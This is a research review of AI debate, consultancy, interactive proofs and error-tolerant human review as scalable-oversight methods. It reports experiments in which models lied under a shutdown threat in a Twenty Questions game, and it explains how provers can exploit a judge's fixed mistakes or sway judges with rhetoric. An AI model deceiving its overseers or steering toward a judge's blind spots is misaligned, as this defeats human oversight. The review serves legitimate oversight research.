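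Elasky and colleagues also tried two independent consultants on the programming problems and report that this did not close the gap with debate. They give differences of +2.1 points (p = 0.24) for Qwen3.5-122B with its judge and −5.6 points (p = 0.003) for Qwen3.5-35B with its judge. These support the conclusion if they measure what the second consultant added. If they instead measure debate's lead over two consultants, debate had no significant advantage with the 122B model and did worse with the 35B model.

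The human experiment with hidden stories suggests that debate does not help simply by showing the judge more evidence. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice the length and quotation limits of each debater, so that both procedures allowed the same amount per round. Judges finished debates after 68% as much text and 61% as much quoted evidence as in consultancies, and were still more accurate. The second expert seems to have improved the choice of evidence rather than its quantity. But in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, training led debaters to use quotations more, so part of the improvement there may come from the amount of evidence.

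The third alternative is that consultancy does badly because experimenters assign half of the consultants to lie. This cannot explain the gains Elasky and colleagues found, because their consultant defended its own solution and their critic was free to agree with it. Debate still beat consultancy by 14 points or more on three of the five pairings under their main prompt.

However, assigning some consultants to lie could explain much of the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy with human experts. Judges accepted 40% of the dishonest consultants and, by implication, about 88% of the honest ones. If those rates stayed the same, judges would reach 84% accuracy, the same as in debate, with a consultant that chose the right side about 86% of the time.

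*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares the scores a consultant gets when it argues for each answer, so the comparison does not depend on how often the consultant would choose the right side.

### Questions to a single system

Judges in a consultancy can already ask whatever they like, but asking questions doesn't seem to help them much. In preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and they note that Khan and colleagues found the same. Human judges who couldn't see the stories they were asked about could also question the consultant, and dishonest consultants still often deceived them.

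These results are what the theory predicts for questions whose answers the judge can't check. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their model of human review, where a request for clarification may guide later checks but does not count as evidence.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day trained small neural networks to decide whether two graphs of 7 to 11 points were isomorphic, a question with a checkable answer. They used 10,000 pairs of graphs and ten training runs per protocol. The verifier's network had fewer layers than the prover's, which limited the differences it could detect alone.

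A verifier that could question one prover learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly, while one that received a single message and asked nothing did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a simple strategy that requires asking questions. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can return a similar point, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The verifier can compare two points even when it can't compare the whole graphs.

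Interacting with the prover helped most when verifiers couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to solve it by asking questions. This supports the claim that checkable answers make questions useful. The experiment didn't test whether the questions also have to be unpredictable, because the prover never knew them in advance.

Verifiers with two provers did not improve on the graph task, whether the provers competed or were on the same side. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the questioning strategy being harder to learn with more provers, so the result is not good evidence against debate.

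### Accuracy and complexity classes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* also lists the complexity class of each arrangement. It places debate and questioning a single prover in the same class, and questioning two separated provers in a higher one. The experiments don't necessarily test this ranking.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's larger experiment, accuracy did not follow the protocols' complexity classes. They took 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct program and one containing a subtle bug, and trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers to tell the two apart. The median bug changed only seven characters, so an opponent could point it out in a few words. Questioning one prover and questioning two separated provers both raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, and debate gained less. If accuracy had followed the classes, debate would have matched questioning one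 prover, and questioning two separated provers would have done better than either.

Debate's smaller gain also counts against the prediction that debate should do best on short errors that someone can name, although the training method complicates the comparison. At each stage, the researchers trained only on conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly. The debate verifier and the lone verifier were already reluctant to accept programs, and this training made them more reluctant. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the true answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate and the interactive protocols changed little, so part of the 11% came from a badly trained baseline.

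An experiment, unlike a complexity class, covers only one set of judges and provers, on problems of limited size. The judges' accuracy can show that debate helped them more than consultancy did on those questions, and differences between conditions can suggest why. These results can't show that a procedure can decide every problem in PSPACE, or that a stronger liar would fail to fool the judges.

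Hammond and Adam-Day came closer to measuring soundness by running each test program ten times and counting those on which the verifier was wrong every time, mistakes that repeating the protocol would not correct. Two separated provers produced the fewest of them under the original training method, and debate did particularly well under the revised one. But the count covers only the provers that the researchers trained. To study how each procedure scales, an experiment would have to limit how much the judge reads while the programs get longer, and compare how quickly accuracy falls.

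### Copies that cannot see one another

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) have a model play Twenty Questions. The model secretly picks one object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers some general questions about it. The researchers then make an isolated copy of the whole conversation for each object on the list, and in each copy they ask whether the model picked that object. An honest model says yes in exactly one copy.

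GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3-235B played about 300 games per condition. Without any threat, there were no games in which every copy of the model said no. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, every copy said no in 26.7% of Gemini's games, 42.0% of Qwen's and none of GPT-4o's. When the instructions only defined a "yes" as losing, the rates were 1.3% for Gemini, 0.3% for Qwen and zero for GPT-4o.

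Someone who sees only one denial can't tell whether it is dishonest, because an honest model would also answer no for three of the four objects. The contradiction appears only in the full set of answers, where the model has answered no for all four. In one continuous conversation, a model could avoid this by using its earlier answers: after answering no for the first three objects, it could answer yes for the fourth.

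The experiment didn't include that continuous conversation, so it shows that isolated copies can expose a lie but not that ordinary questioning would have missed it. The researchers required the model to write its chosen object in a separate field of every reply, and someone reading that field might have caught some false denials from a single copy's replies. The test also misses a consistent lie. If the model picked the apple and every copy pretended it was the banana, exactly one copy would say yes, as in an honest game.

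In its programming experiment, *Neural Interactive Proofs* compared questioning one prover with questioning two that couldn't communicate. Average accuracy was about the same, but the verifier was always wrong on fewer programs when it questioned two provers. Guan and colleagues' rewinding experiment doesn't test the prediction, because its prover was a program that never lied. A test would require asking the same model the same questions, once in a single conversation and once across isolated copies, and comparing how many lies each method exposed.

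## What happens when the judge makes mistakes

A formal verifier makes mistakes only when its random choices are unlucky, and repeating the protocol can make these mistakes arbitrarily rare. People and language models also make systematic mistakes, which repetition may not correct. A judge who misunderstands a statistical term today will probably misunderstand it tomorrow, and a prover who knows this could exploit it.

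### What repetition can correct

Taking the majority of 11 independent judgements reduces a 30% chance of error to about 8%, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If each judgement is more likely to be wrong than right, repetition makes the result worse. With a 60% chance of error per judgement, for example, the majority of 11 is wrong 75% of the time.

Asking several people helps only if they don't share the mistake. Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the question, which helps if the wording caused the error.

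Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining the verdicts of small groups of their human judges. After debate, the share of group votes that were right rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with simple voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. These were the largest gains in the experiment, but most of the improvement came from the debate. The same judges were right 61.3% of the time individually after debate, so simple voting added only about one point. A majority vote of three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would have been right 67% of the time. The percentages imply only 72 groups, which is too few to distinguish 62.5% from 67%.

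The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their errors. When they were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in only 28% of verdicts. Confidence is probably less useful after consultancy, because *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

With model judges, Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing a panel from three judges to seven. Their experiment is a poor test of repetition, because they gave the judges true or false beliefs and, in half the panels, gave the majority the false one.

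The results on discussion are more informative. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models, with different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges discussed the debate (p = 0.006). Panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In three-judge panels of copies that had to reach agreement, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Discussion among copies therefore mostly spread the majority's view, whether or not it was right.

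### A prover that looks for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge misjudges 1% of statements, with the mistakes scattered independently, and a prover can choose among 500 false statements, any of which would win its case if the judge accepted it. The probability that the judge would get all 500 right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A prover that can predict the judge's mistakes would therefore win about 99.3% of the time, even though the judge is right about 99% of statements. With only 69 false statements to choose from, it would still win about half the time.

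The prover gains by choosing among statements only because the judge's mistakes are fixed. If the judge instead had an independent 1% chance of error each time it judged a statement, every statement would be equally likely to succeed and choosing wouldn't help. Likewise, a prover in sumcheck can't beat the 2/101 bound by choosing its polynomial, because the bound holds for every false polynomial it could send. To keep a prover with 500 options below a 1% chance of success, a judge with fixed errors could misjudge no more than about one statement in 50,000.

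If the judge is a model, a prover can find the judge's mistakes by running a copy of it. A prover can also learn to exploit these mistakes without any plan to deceive, because training rewards arguments that fool the judge and so makes them more common. In the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model trained without a critic eventually learned to fool its judge in this way.

### What an opponent can correct

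A debater can expose an opponent's false statement if the judge recognises the flaw once the debater points it out. If the judge is wrong about the final point, the lying debater wins.

Suppose a clinic needs a supplier that has a licence and is within budget, and it has two to choose from.

| Supplier | Has a licence | Is within budget |
|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | No |
| South | No | Yes |

Alice falsely claims that at least one supplier meets both requirements. She names a supplier, Bob disputes one of the two requirements, and the judge rules on it. If the judge makes no mistakes, Bob wins by disputing the price if Alice names North, or the licence if Alice names South.

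Suppose the judge always mistakenly thinks North's price is within budget. Alice names North, and Bob loses whichever requirement he disputes, so one wrong answer out of four has reversed the result. Wrongly denying that North has a licence would be harmless, because it would not make Alice's claim succeed. But Alice chooses the supplier, so she can pick one where the judge's mistake helps her. With 500 suppliers that each fail one requirement, she would be in the same position as the prover with 500 false statements.

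Debate with perfect play therefore finds what follows from the judge's own answers, including the wrong ones, just as the oracle theorems imply.

If the rules let Bob take the dispute further, he could also split North's price into separate questions about the machine, delivery and installation, and the judge might get all three right. But Alice can use the extra questions too, because the judge might get any of them wrong.

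With other claims, the judge can make one mistake and still reach the right verdict. Suppose Alice claims that most of nine trials found a drug effective, when only three did. She names five trials, Bob disputes one, and the judge checks it. If the judge would wrongly accept one of the other six trials, Alice can name four that would pass, but her fifth would fail if Bob disputed it. To win, she needs the judge to be wrong about two trials. Robust computations have this advantage, but one bad habit can cause several mistakes. For example, a judge who never notices a missing control group will accept every trial with that flaw.

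Random errors cause a different problem in Li and colleagues' protocol, which may take about 4,700 debates to catch a liar. If people misjudge a random 1% of final claims, an honest Alice will also appear to have lied in about 47 of those debates.

Asking 11 people about each final claim easily fixes this problem, because the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. It doesn't help with a mistake that all 11 share. An honest debater who predicts such a mistake can give the answer the judge would give, and the verdict will be consistent but wrong.

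### Rhetoric in debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much rhetoric can change the verdicts of human judges. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models argue over which of two suspects was guilty. The judges had not read the stories. In most of the debates, one side used a technique aimed at a known human bias:

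- **Anchoring:** arranging the argument so that early information dominates.
- **Verbosity:** making the argument longer.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** using technical language that adds nothing to the argument.

The researchers applied each technique sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the other side. Each of the 400 participants judged one debate, and 369 passed the checks for attention and reading speed. The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

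A shift of this size is close to debate's nine- or ten-point lead over consultancy in the experiments with human judges. Majority voting can make the shift larger. Suppose 60% of judges would normally side with the truth, and the liar's rhetoric reduces this to 51.4%. If the judges' remaining errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote of 11 judges falls from 75% to 54%.

The experiment may overstate how well these techniques usually work. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new one. This filtering is a mild version of a prover searching for the judge's mistakes. The long arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in substance as well as length.

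More importantly, the opponent could not respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulating side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. An opponent who could say "that is a false choice" might have reduced the effect. The study therefore shows that judges can be swayed in a debate, but not how well a good opponent could protect them or what happens when both sides use the same techniques, as they might after training.

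Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. A jury would only help with the effect that Liu and colleagues found if its members reacted differently to the same rhetoric.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate's transcript conveys to the judge.

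### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving proposed a way to protect debate against systematic errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who disputes Alice's claim, chooses a set of at most a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever a person answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with his own.

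If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong. Alice then faces a judge who makes no mistakes, and she loses. If her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore wins only if her argument would still convince the judge after any change to a fraction ε of the answers.

Suppose ε is 5% and Alice claims that most passages in a document are good. People may wrongly reject 5% of the passages and Bob can reject another 5%, so she can be sure of winning only if more than 60% are good. If she claims that every passage is good, she always loses, because Bob has to overrule only one answer. The rule prevents false claims from succeeding, but it also prevents Alice from proving true claims that depend on a few answers.

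The 5% limit could apply to the questions people normally get or to the questions trained debaters put to them. Irving points out that these may be very different. If the limit applies to normal questions, debaters could concentrate on strange ones that make up less than 5% of them. Bob could then overrule every answer in the debate, and Alice could not win even with a strong argument. If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, people may be wrong on far more than 5% of them, because training rewards debaters for finding questions that people get wrong.

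The results of Liu and colleagues also make the assumption harder to defend. In their experiment, presenting the same case differently led to different verdicts. If debaters write the text that the judge reads, they can influence how often the judge is wrong as well as which questions the judge gets.

Bob's set of questions may also be far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start, then ask Cliff about each question as it comes up and rewind him every time. The judge also tests Cliff on randomly drawn questions to make sure he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff has to decide in advance how he would treat any question that might arise, which Irving says could be very hard.

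One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers to the questions. A reply suggested giving some questions to teams of experts with more time and comparing their answers with the ordinary ones, though this misses any error that the experts also make. The reply's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. This method bases ε on whether the system remains useful, not on how often people are wrong.

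The same commenter doubted that many useful arguments would still work. Suppose the judge can ask an oracle whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule every one of them. A debate about a single contract could have the same problem if ε is measured over questions about all contracts.

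Irving's argument also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, Bob can protect the judge only from errors he can find and describe efficiently.

### A review that allows for human error

Zhang and colleagues treat the human reviewer as the verifier, so a claim can be true or false whatever the reviewer thinks. One AI system makes a claim, and the reviewer performs a series of checks. Three numbers describe each check:

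- **q** is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer performs the check correctly.
- **c** is the lowest chance that the reviewer performs the check correctly.
- **a** is the lowest chance that an honest system gives an answer good enough to pass a correctly performed check.

In the model, a badly performed check always lets a false claim through, which is the worst case. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With q = 0.5 and c = 0.95, this upper bound is 0.525.

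The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1, divides it by 0.525 after each passed check, and rejects the claim at the first failure. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the reviewer accepts only when the value reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Four passes bring the value to 13 and five to 25, so the reviewer accepts after five.

The soundness theorem guarantees that a false claim reaches the threshold of 20 with probability at most 5%, whatever the system does. The evidence value starts at 1. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the value by 1/0.525 with probability at most 0.525 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so on average it never grows. This gives it at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The checks don't have to be independent, and the reviewer can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, as long as the 0.525 bound still holds for each check.

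The completeness theorem guarantees that if the claim is true and the system is honest, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of a × c over all the checks needed. With a = 0.98 and c = 0.95, each check contributes a factor of 0.931.

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 69.9% |
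| 10 | 0.2% | 48.9% |

Every extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims, they need at least five checks, but to accept at least 80% of true claims, they can use no more than three. The theorems therefore can't guarantee both targets with any number of checks.

Better checks can solve this. In one of the paper's examples, a correctly performed check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer performs about 98% of checks correctly. Any review of 2 to 11 checks then accepts at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones.

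The conference schedule from the start of this comparison does badly under the same rules. With 100 requirements and a reviewer who checks 90% of them correctly, a schedule must pass 332 checks to keep the acceptance rate for false claims at or below 5%. A perfect schedule would almost certainly fail at least one of them, because a single mistake by the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer could repeat a failed check, but this would also give a false claim another chance to pass, so that procedure would need its own analysis.

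### Small checks against one large check

Splitting a review into small checks can still help if each check is much easier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices A and B to get C. The reviewer could redo the whole multiplication, or could pick a random list t of zeros and ones and check whether A(Bt) equals Ct, which takes much less calculation. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time.

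The example assumes that the reviewer does the full multiplication correctly with probability 0.938. The reviewer would then accept a false claim with probability up to 6.2%, even though the method is exact. Five of the small tests reduce this to 3.3% while accepting a true claim at least 91.1% of the time. If the targets are to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true claim at least 90% of the time, only the small tests can meet both, and only with exactly five tests.

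The researchers assumed the reliability figures rather than measuring them. The full multiplication also meets both targets if they halve the mental effort they assume it takes. They also assume a particular formula for how mental effort reduces reliability, which nobody has tested on human reviewers.

### Fixed mistakes in the same model

The number c has to hold for every check the reviewer might make, after any conversation the system might have steered. Suppose an organiser checks 95% of a schedule's requirements correctly but always misses conflicts around midnight, so c is 0 for those checks. A dishonest system could put the schedule's only conflict there, and the organiser would never find it, however many checks they made.

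The theorems assume that any human errors are random rather than fixed, so a study in which people perform 95% of checks correctly on average can't justify setting c to 0.95. Researchers would need evidence that people are reliable on each kind of check. Zhang and colleagues add that even accurate answers can make a check harder if the system presents them confusingly, so the evidence would also have to cover systems that do this on purpose.

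### Simulations with model reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model reviewed the answers and could accept an answer, reject it or challenge a weak point in the argument. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection from which they used 513 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the reviewer accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

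| Prover and reviewer | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
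| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

The two Claude models were tested on two sets of questions. On GPQA Diamond, 94% of the answers that Haiku accepted were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 15% were, and Haiku was at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer's record on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

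They also instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's own wrong answers (15%), but the comparison is uneven because those were probably on the harder questions, while the assigned wrong answers covered all 198.

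The prover had only one attempt at defending each lie. If a prover could try ten different defences, each with an independent 9.1% chance of success, at least one would work about 61% of the time. The simulations also didn't train the prover against Haiku. Such training would have let the prover learn what Haiku tends to miss.

None of this tests the theorems. Haiku and the other reviewers chose their own challenges and applied no acceptance threshold, so the acceptance rates don't provide values for q or c. No people took part. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which people review matched claims through either one large check or several small ones, with the same total time. The experiment would record which checks people made and whether they made them correctly.
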